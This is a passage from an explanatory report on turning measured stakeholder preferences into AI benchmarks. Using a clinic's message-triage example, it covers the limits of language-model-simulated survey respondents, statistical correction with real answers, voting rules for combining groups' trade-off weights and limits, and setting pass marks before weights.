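Open-ended answers differ too. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 29.6% of human respondents wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11.1% of language-model answers. The typical model answer mentioned four themes, while the typical human answer mentioned one. A clinic that read simulated patient answers might conclude that patients had many moderate concerns and overlook the one they felt strongly about.

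*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models did not show the response biases that people show in surveys, but did react to wording changes that leave human answers unchanged. A researcher who tests a questionnaire on a model could therefore miss problems that patients would have and fix others that they would not.

### Simulated choice experiments

A benchmark needs trade-off rates, so testing simulated respondents on choice experiments is more relevant than testing them on opinion polls. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) reran six published political science experiments, with 13 separate set-ups and five models. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of a real participant and faced the same choices.

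In all 13 set-ups, the simulated respondents as a group chose each feature about as often as people did. But no model predicted individual participants' choices well enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. The models usually got the direction of an effect right but often got its size wrong. Results also varied between models, often by more than sampling error would explain.

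A simulation can get the direction of patients' preferences right and still give the wrong W. The clinic's choice experiment gave coefficients of −0.10 for misses and −0.02 for false alarms, so W was 95. Suppose a simulation gave −0.05 and −0.03. It would correctly show that patients dislike both errors and dislike misses more, but W would be about 32, and the clinic would install system B instead of A.

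Other studies have found similar errors. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites one in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for laptop storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on an unpublished Korean experiment on buying instant noodles, which they were unlikely to have seen. The models reproduced the broad effects of different promotions but not how much the quantities bought varied between shoppers. Asking the models to reason explicitly made the match worse.

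Hung and colleagues deliberately used models such as GPT-4o rather than more advanced ones, so the best current models might do better. But all six experiments were already published, and the models may have learned some of the results in training, which should have made the task easier.

### Simulated staff in a hospital

Boresta and colleagues tested whether language models could supply weights for decisions about running a hospital. They used small models from the Qwen3.5 family that a hospital could run on its own computers. In the first experiment, a model played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. In each role, it used a scale of 1 to 9 to rate the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime.

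The initial ratings looked sensible. The rating for waiting time rose by about 0.6 points on average when the prompt described longer waits, and each role gave more weight to its own main concern than the others did. The three roles then revised their ratings over three rounds, in which they either saw only one another's scores or also exchanged arguments. Before the discussion, all 12 measures of the differences between roles were clearly positive. Afterwards, only 3 were when the roles had seen only scores, and only 1 was when they had also exchanged arguments. Moving every score part of the way towards the average necessarily preserved all 12. A simulated discussion is therefore a poor substitute for a citizens' jury, because it can erase the differences in priorities that the clinic wanted to learn about.

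In the second experiment, two models compared pairs of set-ups for an emergency department. In each pair, one option had shorter waits and the other needed fewer opening hours at a minor injuries unit. The smaller model picked whichever option came first 86% to 90% of the time. In 30 further questions, one option was better on both measures, but the smaller model chose the worse option six times, each time when that option was listed first. The larger model never chose the worse option. When there was a trade-off, though, it still chose the first option 69% to 82% of the time, whereas someone who ignored the order would have done so half the time.

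The researchers also estimated a trade-off weight for each combination of model and role. Only two of the six combinations, both with the larger model, showed clear evidence that waiting times and opening hours helped predict the choices after accounting for the order of the options. When the model played an operations manager, its weight implied opening the unit for about 7.5 extra hours a week to cut the average wait by one minute, with a plausible range of 5.8 to 16.8 hours. When it played a patient, the estimate was 12.6 hours, and the range had no upper limit.

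Stronger models may be less sensitive to order. But Boresta and colleagues compared the models only with each other and with themselves. They had no answers from real patients or staff, so a model could pass all their checks and still make a trade-off that no patient would make.

### Simulating one person

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to use language models to predict the judgements of 32 trained annotators. Each annotator compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and could prefer either answer or stay neutral. The researchers gave the models examples of an annotator's earlier judgements, sometimes with recorded explanations or a log of the annotator's clicks. The explanations improved the predictions, but the click logs often made them worse.

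The configuration that He and colleagues recommend correctly predicted 58.1% of judgements about harmlessness and 55.8% of those about helpfulness. Without examples from the annotator, the same model correctly predicted 48.2% and 50.0%. Despite this improvement, the method did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts each annotator's most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method was right about 36% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

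The study used models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its participants also didn't repeat their judgements, so we don't know how high the accuracy could have been. In the Australian screening survey, only 74% of respondents gave the same answer to a repeated question. Even so, the result gives the clinic little reason to replace a nurse with her digital twin. *Answering the persona, not the person* likewise concludes that its findings don't support using simulated respondents in this way.

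### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A model can be biased and still be useful if researchers measure the bias. Prediction-powered inference does this by comparing predictions with the real answers of a small sample:

corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients and wants to know what share would accept system B. A language model predicts each patient's answer from their age, sex and so on, and 70% of the predictions are "yes". The clinic also asks a random sample of 200 patients. The model predicted that 72% of them would say yes, but only 60% do. The predictions were 12 percentage points too high in the sample, so the clinic subtracts 12 points from 70% to get a corrected estimate of 58%.

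The correction removes the bias on average, however large it is. But whether the predictions make the estimate more precise depends on how well they match individual patients:

| | Survey of 200 alone | With a model that is right about 170 of the 200 | With a model that is right about 140 of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Standard error (typical sampling error) | 3.5 points | 2.6 points | 3.8 points |
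| Equivalent number of patients surveyed | 200 | about 340 | about 165 |

The better model makes the survey as precise as a survey of about 340 patients. The worse model predicts correctly for 70% of people, but using it makes the clinic's estimate less precise than using no predictions at all. The clinic could avoid this by giving weak predictions less weight.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much predicted answers improved the precision of results for 83 questions from two large US surveys. They predicted answers from details such as age, education and income, which were also available for more than 3 million people in a census survey. Predictions from conventional statistical models trained on survey answers improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by about 7% to 12%. For language models, the equivalent increase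 in sample size was below 3%.

Stronger language models than the ones in that study are now available, and demographic details give only limited information about a person's opinions. But language models have an advantage on new questions because they don't need past answers to the same question. A statistical model needed about 1,000 real answers to match GPT-5-mini at predicting how people rated their own health.

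The method needs a sample that represents the same population as the larger file. If anxious patients ignore the clinic's survey, the correction will be wrong too. The sample must also be big enough to measure the bias reliably, and the model shouldn't have learned from the answers the clinic uses to correct it. Wei and Zhu also found that gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients than for averages. Since W is a ratio of coefficients, the method will probably help less with W than with a simple percentage. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) mentions a method for combining simulated and human answers in choice experiments.

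Bang and colleagues propose a simpler approach, which counts the model's estimate as a certain number of extra respondents. If 50 patients are asked and 60% say yes, while a model worth 31 respondents estimates 70%, the weighted average is about 64%. On average, this is as accurate as asking 81 people. But unlike the previous method, it leaves part of the model's bias in the answer. The clinic also couldn't assume that its model was worth 31 respondents, since that figure comes mainly from questions about US politics.

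Real answers can be even more valuable when they are included in the prompt. Without them, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates of the views of a subgroup, such as younger voters, were worth 27 respondents. When Bang and colleagues added how the whole population had answered, the estimates were worth 163. The model's errors for a subgroup resembled its errors for the whole population, so the overall result let it correct both.

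### The case for simulated respondents

The strongest practical argument for simulated answers is that they save time and money. A model can answer thousands of questions in the time it takes to recruit one patient, without fatigue affecting the later choice sets. Hung and colleagues also see value in simulated pilots, which let researchers test a design before they pay human participants. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), simulated answers are used to improve the questionnaire and the analysis plan but are left out of the final data.

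Simulated answers are likely to be least accurate for people whom surveys rarely reach. Defenders hope models can fill this real gap in the data, but in tests by Bang and colleagues, even the best model provided only as much information as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of populations underrepresented online, such as those in Africa and Latin America.

A better argument for simulation is that developers who don't use it often ask nobody. A developer who ranks systems by accuracy assumes that W is 1, and a simulation that returned 30 would probably be closer to what patients think. The developer could reasonably use the simulated value as a placeholder until they ask some patients, as long as they label it as a guess.

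### Objections that better models may not remove

Using models to set standards for other models risks circularity. Suppose a language model underestimates how much patients mind having their messages sent to an outside company. If the same model reads the messages and simulates the patients, the standard used to judge it will contain the same error. Adding models from other developers gives limited protection. Together, the sixteen simulators that Bang and colleagues tested were as informative as 25 respondents, barely more than the best one alone. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

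Simulation can also create false precision. If the clinic treated its 10,000 predictions as real answers, it would report that 70% of patients accept system B, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 71%. The corrected estimate was 58%. Generating a million more predictions would narrow the interval further but would not correct the bias.

The objection about legitimacy would apply even to a perfect simulation. An accurate election forecast doesn't give the predicted winner the right to govern. One reason to consult patients is that they can object, ask a question nobody had thought of, or agree only on certain conditions. If a clinic consulted only simulated patients and then missed a real patient's message, it could not honestly tell that person that patients had accepted the risk.

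### Where simulation is safe to use

The clinic can use a language model to simulate patients while it prepares its survey. This could help it spot a choice set in which one option is obviously better, or pick levels for false alarms that are likely to divide opinion. It should still try the draft on a few real patients, who may misunderstand questions that a model handles without trouble. The clinic can also try random weights to see whether the choice of system depends on W at all, and run its analysis on planted answers to check that it works.

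A benchmark's developers can also use a model to get more information from a sample of real answers, if they publish the estimate from people alone next to the corrected one. Some questions will benefit more than others, and *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to divide a fixed number of human answers between questions before collecting any. Bang and colleagues recommend asking at least a few people every question, and keeping full human samples for high-stakes questions and underrepresented groups.

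On current evidence, the clinic shouldn't take W or a pass mark from simulated answers alone, or use them to predict what a particular nurse would accept. It also shouldn't use them to fill in for patients who didn't reply, such as those who speak little English. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* proposes using human evidence on the specific question to decide whether to trust a simulation, correct it or abandon it. Without real answers to compare with, the clinic can't tell which of these to do.

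## Combining the answers of people who disagree

Suppose the clinic has asked real people and found a W of 12 among its nurses, 40 among its managers and 300 among its patients. For simplicity, assume everyone within a group agrees. The nurses should want system C, the managers B and the patients A, but the clinic can install only one. These groups differ more than the patients and professionals did in the bowel-screening study, but the problem is the same.

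### Who gets a say

At the clinic, nurses use the message system, IT staff operate it, patients don't use it but are affected by its misses, and managers are liable when something goes wrong. Value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, would add many more people, because it counts anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it as a stakeholder. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test this definition on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison earns more if the software overestimates the risk, so the definition makes the owner a stakeholder whose views should shape the design. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that the definition needs to separate moral obligations from financial ones. Designers can narrow the list to "key" stakeholders, but they decide who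 those are. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system is open to the public.

The vendor of the message system would also count as a stakeholder under the broad definition, since it loses a sale if the clinic buys nothing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) excludes whoever controls an AI system from its model's stakeholders, because that party already has the final say. Excluding the vendor for this reason seems right. The clinic's managers are harder to classify, because they sign the contract but are also accountable for the misses.

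The way the clinic groups people can decide the result before it calculates anything. In this table, nobody's answer changes:

| How the clinic counts | Median W | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups: nurses, managers and patients | 40 | B |
| Five equal groups, with nurses split into day, evening and night shifts | 12 | C |
| One vote each for 20 nurses, 5 managers and 10,000 patients | 300 | A |

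Some tools leave this choice to the developer. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a developer allocates the seats on a simulated jury to people with specified characteristics, and the software predicts the verdict. The people involved can also set the shares themselves. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with 412 Food Rescue, an organization that matches donated food with places that need it. All but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave the organization's staff 46% of the vote, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Staff came first because they knew the whole operation. Even the donors put donors last or joint last, because their involvement ends once they hand over the food.

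Influence could be based on knowledge, which would favour the clinic's nurses, or on who suffers most from a miss, which would favour its patients. Small differences in each group's share of the vote can change the result. If the nurses had 46% and neither other group had a majority, the median would stay at 40. If they had 51%, it would drop to 12 and C would win. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the shares should themselves be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council that experts advise. Current practice is far from this. The OECD article *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* reports a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted people on narrow details without giving them real power over decisions.

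### Averages and medians

With three equal groups, the average W is about 117, which selects A, mainly because the patients' answer is so large. Even if the patients had only 12% of the weight and the other two groups shared the rest equally, the average would be about 59, still just enough for A. Waggoner, who proposes a weighted average for combining groups' weights in a benchmark score, argues that no group can dominate unless the designer gives it more authority. But this is true only if the groups' weights are on a common scale, and W has no upper limit.

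The average also depends on how the clinic expresses the answers. A W of 12 corresponds to an action threshold of 7.7%, a W of 40 to 2.4%, and a W of 300 to 0.3%. These thresholds average 3.5%, which converts back to a W of about 28 and selects B. With the same answers, the choice between A and B therefore depends on the unit. The median doesn't have this problem, because the middle answer is the same in either unit.

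Averaging W makes sense if a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, because the clinic can then measure the harm to each group in false alarms and add it up. At the clinic, a false alarm is clearly worse for the nurse, who has to open the message, than for patients, most of whom never hear about it. W doesn't measure the size of that difference.

The median needs no such assumption because it ignores how far apart people's answers are. If the patients' W were 41 or 30,000, the median would still be 40. *The Last Vote* (2025) describes using the median as giving up detail for robustness to outliers. With three groups, the median is also just the middle group's answer, so here the managers would decide, although they neither open the flagged messages nor wait for a reply.

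### Reasons to exaggerate

The statistician Francis Galton argued for the median in 1907. His examples, according to the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, were juries that set damages and committees that vote on a sum of money. The chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his objection that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". Any figure other than the median also has a majority against it. At the clinic, for example, both the nurses and the managers would think 117 too high.

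People with reasonable views may also give extreme answers to influence the result. If the clinic announces that it will use the average, patients can guarantee A by reporting 3,000, which raises the average to 1,017. The nurses can't lower the average by nearly as much, because W can't go below zero. Even if they answer zero and the patients answer honestly, the average is 113. If the clinic uses the median, patients gain nothing by reporting 3,000. They could change the result only by reporting less than 40, which would move it further from what they want. The nurses could change it only by reporting more than 40, which would move it further from what they want too. The managers already have the answer they prefer.

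The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that using the lowest answer, or the answer at any other fixed position in the ranking, gives the same protection. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) extends the result to people who report a range of values instead of one number. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that the median can also include fixed votes that belong to nobody. A clinic that wanted to lean towards fewer misses could add two votes of 100. The median of 12, 40, 100, 100 and 300 is 100, which selects A, and still no group could gain by lying.

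All of this assumes that people like a result less the further it is from their favourite. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that real preferences need not work this way. Suppose system A would create so much work that the clinic would have to hire another nurse, while B would add work but no staff. The nurses might then like C best, A second and B least. They could report 300, which would raise the median from 40 to 300 and get A chosen instead of B.

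There is some evidence that people exaggerate when their answers will be averaged. *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups divided a budget between public projects. When the average decided the outcome and the best strategy was easy to see, participants voted for extremes, as theory predicts. A choice experiment makes the strategy harder to see, because nobody states a W directly. But a patient who always picked the system with the fewest misses would still raise the estimate, and the clinic couldn't tell that patient from a sincere non-trader.

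### Approval, vetoes and strict limits

The groups can also state limits. Suppose the patients will accept no more than 2 misses per 1,000 messages, the nurses no more than 140 false alarms, and the managers no more than 5 misses and 200 false alarms. The patients therefore accept only A, the nurses accept B and C, and the managers accept A and B. The table compares five rules:

| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | A case in which it fails |
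|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Each group's W and its share | W = 117, so A | One group exaggerates |
| Median | Each group's W | W = 40, so B | A group at one end has far more at stake |
| Majority approval | The systems each group accepts | A and B | The system serves a small group badly |
| Veto | The systems each group rejects | Nothing | The clinic keeps a process that is worse |
| Strictest limit | Each group's limit on each error | At most 2 misses and 140 false alarms, so nothing | One person misreads the question |

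*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that rules like these encode different moral priorities, so a designer shouldn't choose between them on technical grounds alone.

Majority approval leaves the clinic with two systems and no way to choose between them. More seriously, it can ignore a minority. Suppose 5% of patients write in a language that the system handles badly, and it misses half of their urgent messages. The other 95% have little reason to object. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Grüner, Possajennikov and Hoffmann, 2017) describes requiring more than a simple majority as a way to protect a minority when the harm to it probably exceeds the benefit to everyone else. In the paper's experiment, people proposed more extreme voting rules when the gains and losses from a project were more lopsided. But even a 90% approval requirement wouldn't protect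 the 5% of patients in this example, because the other 95% could meet it on their own.

A veto protects small groups, but it also favors whatever the clinic already does. If the nurses now open messages in the order they arrive, and urgent ones wait for hours, the patients who vetoed B because of its 3 misses may end up worse off. Before offering a veto, the clinic should explain what will happen if no option passes.

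Using the strictest limit produces the same deadlock here, but unlike a veto, it also applies to systems that nobody has seen yet. It resists lying as well as the median does, but it doesn't protect against mistakes. In a survey of 200 patients, a single answer of "zero" would rule out every system. The clinic could instead use the tenth-strictest answer. People still couldn't benefit from lying, and a few careless replies wouldn't determine the limit.

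### Choosing the measures as well as the limits

Bachmann and colleagues treat permission to deploy an AI system as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how groups turn conflicting preferences into a decision. Before development begins, the people affected would agree on which measures matter and on a binding threshold for each. A job-application filter, for example, might need to show sufficiently low bias. Each new use of the same system would need its own authorization.

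Choosing a few measures from a long list resembles electing a committee, and voting theorists have methods for giving different groups fair representation on a committee. Bachmann and colleagues suggest rules based on the median for choosing the thresholds. They know of no work on choosing measures and thresholds together, and call this an open problem.

Combining the groups' limits separately for each measure can let through a system that most groups reject. In the clinic example, if having no limit counts as the loosest possible answer, the median limits are the managers' 5 misses and 200 false alarms. Suppose a vendor offers system F, which averages 2.5 misses and 150 false alarms. F is within both limits, but the patients reject it for its misses and the nurses reject it for its false alarms. The clinic could therefore adopt a system that two of the three groups had called unacceptable,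 even though it used a majority-like rule for each measure.

The choice of measures can also change the limits people want. Patients might accept 5 misses overall if a separate measure ensured that they were not all in one language. Bachmann and colleagues offer a conceptual framework but don't test it on people, so the clinic would have to work out such combinations of measures and limits itself, perhaps with a jury.

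### A mixture that everyone accepts

Even when every system has someone who rejects it, a mixture of systems may be acceptable to everyone. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies mixtures in which a random draw decides which option to use. In one example, there are three people and three options, and at least one person rejects each option. Using the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time satisfies all three people.

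Their method needs only yes-or-no answers. It assumes that each person judges a mixture by its average result and accepts it if that average reaches a personal minimum. The basic algorithm works like this:

1. Propose a mixture that satisfies everyone whose limits are already known. At the start, any mixture will do.
2. Ask the other people in turn whether they accept it. If they all do, stop.
3. If someone refuses, find the limits of what that person will accept. Ask about each system alone, then about mixtures of one they reject and one they accept, halving the remaining range each time.
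4. Return to step 1 with this new information. If no mixture satisfies all the known limits, stop and report that none exists.

Suppose the clinic applies this to A and B, and first proposes using A for every message. The nurses refuse, because 190 false alarms is above their limit of 140. They accept a mixture with 50% A (133 false alarms) but refuse one with 75% (161.5), and after a few more questions the clinic finds that they will accept up to about 56%. The clinic then proposes 56% A and 44% B. This averages 1.9 misses and just under 140 false alarms, so all three groups agree.

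Choo and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds an acceptable mixture whenever one exists, and otherwise shows that none does. No mixture would be acceptable if, for example, the nurses' limit were 100 false alarms, because they would accept at most 21% A while the patients would need at least 50%. The clinic could then stop negotiating and look for a better system.

For n people, m systems and a precision of ε, the number of questions grows in the worst case no faster than:

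n² + n × m × log(1/ε)

Greater precision takes few extra questions because each answer halves the range, but consulting more people takes many more, since any of them might object. A randomized version needs fewer questions on average when people greatly outnumber systems, but for any method that is always right, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of people. The guarantees also require consistent and honest answers. The repeated question in the Australian breast-screening survey showed how inconsistent people can be, and a single wrong "no" could make the algorithm report that no acceptable mixture exists. Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future research. They also show that settling for the mixture that the most people accept would be difficult, because finding it is computationally hard in general.

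Averaging raises a moral problem because each patient faces the risk of the system that reads their message. A patient with chest pain whose message goes to B has a 6% chance of a miss, compared with 2% under A. The clinic can say that everyone faced the same draw and that the average was within the limit the patients had set. The patient can reply that the patients rejected B, and that agreeing to an average is different from agreeing to B for one's own message. If patients meant the limit of 2 misses to cover any system that reads their messages, the clinic was wrong to apply it to the average. The clinic should ask patients whether they meant the limit to apply to each system or to the average before relying on their "yes".

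If the clinic draws again for each message, a patient who writes often will get roughly the same mixture of systems as everyone else. If it assigns each patient to one system permanently, 44% of them will always have the riskier one and get nothing in return. When the clinic knows which patients are in greater danger, such as those with heart disease, sending their messages to A would probably prevent more harm than a draw, and would be easier to explain to the patients who got B. A random mixture seems defensible mainly when the clinic can't identify such patients, makes a fresh draw for each message and tells people about it in advance.

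### Vetoes that depend on a group's size

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, look for a rule between majority approval and giving everyone a veto. People rank the options and mark which ones they accept. The rule may then approve several options, one or none.

Under the rule they favour, the approval-weighted veto core, a group can block an option only if all its members reject it and agree that enough of the other options are better. Larger groups need fewer better options, and an option with fewer supporters is easier to block. A group of s people can block an option with a supporters if:

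s / a > 1 − (share of all options that every member prefers)

At the clinic, the nurses oppose A and the other two groups support it, so s/a is 1/2. The nurses prefer both other systems to A. Those are two-thirds of the options, and 1/2 is more than the remaining 1/3, so the nurses can block A. The patients prefer only A to B, and 1/2 is less than the remaining 2/3, so they can't block B. The managers and patients together can easily block C. That leaves B, which is the managers' first choice and the second choice of the other two groups.

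Dong and colleagues used five datasets to compare this rule with majority approval and with a simpler veto that depends only on the group's share of all voters. The synthetic tests each had 50 artificial voters and 5 options. The Moral Machine tests drew on a large online experiment in which people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas.

| Data | Tests | Majority approval passed an option that a minority could block under the simpler veto | The simpler veto passed an option with less than half the voters' support |
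|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| AI answers to ethical questions | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Priorities for kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The approval-weighted rule never did either of these things. Its design rules out both, so the tests mainly show how often the simpler rules fail. They also show that the approval-weighted rule can be too permissive. In all 60 Moral Machine tests, at least one policy had everyone's approval, yet the rule also passed others that some voters rejected. Dong and colleagues add a further filter to remove these.

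The Moral Machine result provides little information about minorities, because each of the 137 "voters" was a whole country and any minority within it disappeared into the country's average. The countries also hadn't said what they would accept. In half the tests, the researchers assumed that each country approved its favourite 20%, 30% or 40% of 100 random policies. The 319 tests on AI answers are more relevant, because real people had marked some answers as unacceptable. Majority approval overrode a minority in about one in six of these tests. All the tests assume honest voting, and it is not yet known how well the rules would work if people exaggerated.

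### Are some limits rights?

A veto that depends on a group's size gives very small groups almost no power. One patient in 10,000 could almost never block a system. A right, by contrast, protects a person no matter how few others are in the same position.

People who regard some tolerances as rights would say that the 5% of patients whose language the system handles badly shouldn't have to accept missed emergencies so that the other 95% get faster replies. The majority can accept a risk only for itself. Trade-off rates don't protect these patients, because with any finite W, enough saved minutes of nursing time outweigh a missed stroke. On this view, the clinic should fix the limit first and use W only to choose among the systems that meet it.

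The opposing view is that every option carries some risk. Nurses overlook urgent messages too, so a right never to have one's urgent message missed would rule out people as well as software. Strict limits can also harm other patients. If the clinic rejects all three systems because of their errors in one language, some patients who write in other languages will wait longer, and a few may be harmed. Somebody also has to decide which limits are rights and where to set them. A majority would be setting limits meant to restrain it, and experts may decide without ever having asked the minority.

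These objections apply more strongly to a fixed number than to the idea of a right. Choo and colleagues note that people often judge a new system against what they would otherwise have. The clinic could promise that no language group will have a larger share of its urgent messages missed than under current practice. The clinic can always meet this limit by leaving things as they are. It can also have nurses keep reading every message from the affected patients and use the system for everyone else, so neither side has to compromise. But a group the clinic already serves badly gains nothing from this promise and may need a stricter limit.

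Whoever sets such a boundary should explain it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what a safety constraint rules out, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. The case for exempting a limit from a vote seems strongest when the harm is severe, the people at risk can't avoid the system, and the benefits go mostly to others. Missed emergencies among patients who write in a minority language meet all three conditions. A clinic can reasonably vote on how many false alarms its nurses open in a day, since that doesn't meet all three.

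## Building a benchmark from measured preferences

Once the clinic has values of W and limits that it is prepared to defend, it can turn them into a benchmark. It has to describe how it will use the message system, choose what to measure, set the pass marks, set the weights and report the results. A careless choice at any of these steps can produce a benchmark that no longer reflects what people said they would accept.

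### Specifying the deployment

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to turn people's concerns into things an evaluator can measure. A team first gathers information about the stakeholders, the current workflow and the rules that apply. It then collects concerns through interviews, workshops or surveys, and groups them into constructs, which are explicitly defined properties, behaviours or outcomes. Finally, it lists observable indicators for each construct. The team records all this, along with what it still doesn't know, in a document called a Context Brief.

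Their example is a hypothetical rail operator that wants AI to rank applicants for control-room jobs. Staff worry that colleagues will rely on the tool too much, so "over-reliance" becomes a construct. According to the brief, recruiters under time pressure may accept the top-ranked candidates. The evaluators therefore need to know how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records it when they do, which they can't learn by testing the ranking model on its own.

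At the clinic, the same exercise might produce this:

| Concern | Construct | Indicator | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: will someone see my message in time? | Missed urgent messages | Share of messages a senior nurse calls urgent that the system leaves unflagged | Test set |
| Nurse: will I spend my shift on messages that could wait? | False-alarm workload | False alarms per 1,000 messages | Test set |
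| Patient: does it work in my language? | Unequal service | Miss rate in the language the system handles worst | Test set |
| Manager: will we stop trusting the flags? | Alert fatigue | Time between a flag and a nurse opening the message | Live clinic |

A language model can help by summarizing policies and proposing topics, but Holmes and colleagues say that someone usually has to talk to the people involved to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure. They have not yet tried the method in a real deployment, and they warn that many organizations lack the skills for it and that the internal documents it relies on are often incomplete or out of date. The brief can establish that the clinic should count missed urgent messages, but the clinic still has to ask people how many they would accept.

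### Pass marks before weights

A weighted score lets a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on another. This suits rates of exchange but not limits, so the clinic should apply its pass marks first and use weights only to choose among the systems that pass.

*When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) uses this order to choose a language model for an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. The method first removes models that break a hard constraint, such as a data-protection rule. It then removes any model that another one beats on every criterion, and any that is too unlikely to complete the task. It applies weights to energy, cost and time only if several models are left.

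One of their illustrative tasks has 40 steps, including an irreversible payment. The agent must succeed within two attempts at least 95% of the time, so each attempt needs a success rate of at least 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Energy per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 82% | 19.6 Wh |
| 99% | 67% | 13.2 Wh |
| 97% | 30% | 8.1 Wh |

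Only the first model passes. A buyer who weighted only energy and set no pass mark would choose the third, which would fail to complete about half of its tasks within two attempts.

This order also reduces arguments about weights. For short tasks that the agent can freely repeat, one of the example models is best on all three of energy, cost and time, so the weights don't affect the choice. In other cases no model passes, though a weighted score would still rank one first. Siraj and Barbati tested 15 models on two synthetic tasks, and on the harder one no model could meet a 90% success requirement in a single attempt when the task was longer than about nine steps. In such cases they advise changing the task, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible step.

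A benchmark should apply hard limits even before it removes systems that look worse on every measure. One of the example models is less reliable than another and uses more energy, money and time, but it can take in longer documents. If the task needs that capacity, the limit rules out the more reliable model, and the less reliable one becomes a candidate again.

The drawback of a pass mark is that a tiny difference can decide the result. If the limit is missing 8% of urgent messages, a system that misses 8.1% fails even if it produces almost no false alarms. People who would be unhappy with this result probably had in mind a rate of exchange between missed messages and false alarms, so the clinic should check before it treats their answer as a pass mark.

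The clinic should also set its pass marks before it sees any results. In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose a record that a team completes each time it evaluates a version of a language-model system. The record includes a minimum score for each measure and for the average. They tried it on a system that drafts statistical evidence for claims under California's Racial Justice Act. An AI judge gave the drafts an average of 0.92 out of 1, but the team had not set minimum scores in advance. A minimum of 0.80 on each of the nine measures would have failed the system on two of them. The team decided to keep working on the system.

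### Turning part-worths into weights

Waggoner proposes a framework called H-Bench that builds the results of choice experiments directly into a benchmark. Its core has four steps. For each group of stakeholders h and each measure k:

1. Add up the part-worths of the measure's levels to get a utility: u(h,k) = Σ β(h,k,level)
2. Convert the utility into a weight with a function g: w(h,k) = g(u(h,k))
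3. Combine the groups, giving group h a share a(h): w(k) = Σ a(h) × w(h,k)
4. Score each system by its results M(k): score = Σ w(k) × M(k)

An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which developers set all the weights and never change them. H-Bench is attractive because anyone can trace a weight back to the groups that contributed to it. However, Waggoner presents no empirical results, and the formulas cause problems when applied to the clinic's choice experiment.

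The problem starts with the first step. A choice experiment shows only how much better one level is than another, so analysts have to fix a zero point for each attribute. A common convention makes the part-worths of each attribute add up to zero:

| | Part-worths (rounded) | Sum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (2%, 6%, 12%) | 0.467, 0.067, −0.533 | 0 | 1.00 |
| False alarms (3%, 8%, 20%) | 0.147, 0.047, −0.193 | 0 | 0.34 |
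| Processing (clinic, outside company) | 0.150, −0.150 | 0 | 0.30 |

Every sum is zero, so H-Bench gives all three measures the same weight whatever people chose. If one level of each attribute is set to zero, which is another convention, the sum for misses is −1.4 when that level is 2% and +1.6 when it is 12%. The range in utility is 1.00 in every case, so it is a better starting point, but like relative importance it depends on which levels the researchers tested. The change in utility for each additional error is better still, because it doesn't depend on the range of levels if the effect is linear. In this experiment it gives the W of 95 calculated earlier.

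The second step has a different flaw. Waggoner requires that multiplying all of a group's utilities by the same number leave its relative weights unchanged. Formally, g(λu) must equal λ^α × g(u) for some fixed α, so every doubling of a utility must multiply the weight by the same factor. Only one of the paper's three suggested functions for g meets this condition, the one that keeps positive utilities as they are and sets negative ones to zero. With the exponential function, doubling a utility from 1 to 2 multiplies the weight by 2.7, but doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies the weight by 7.4. With the logistic function, the same doublings multiply the weight by 1.20 and 1.11.

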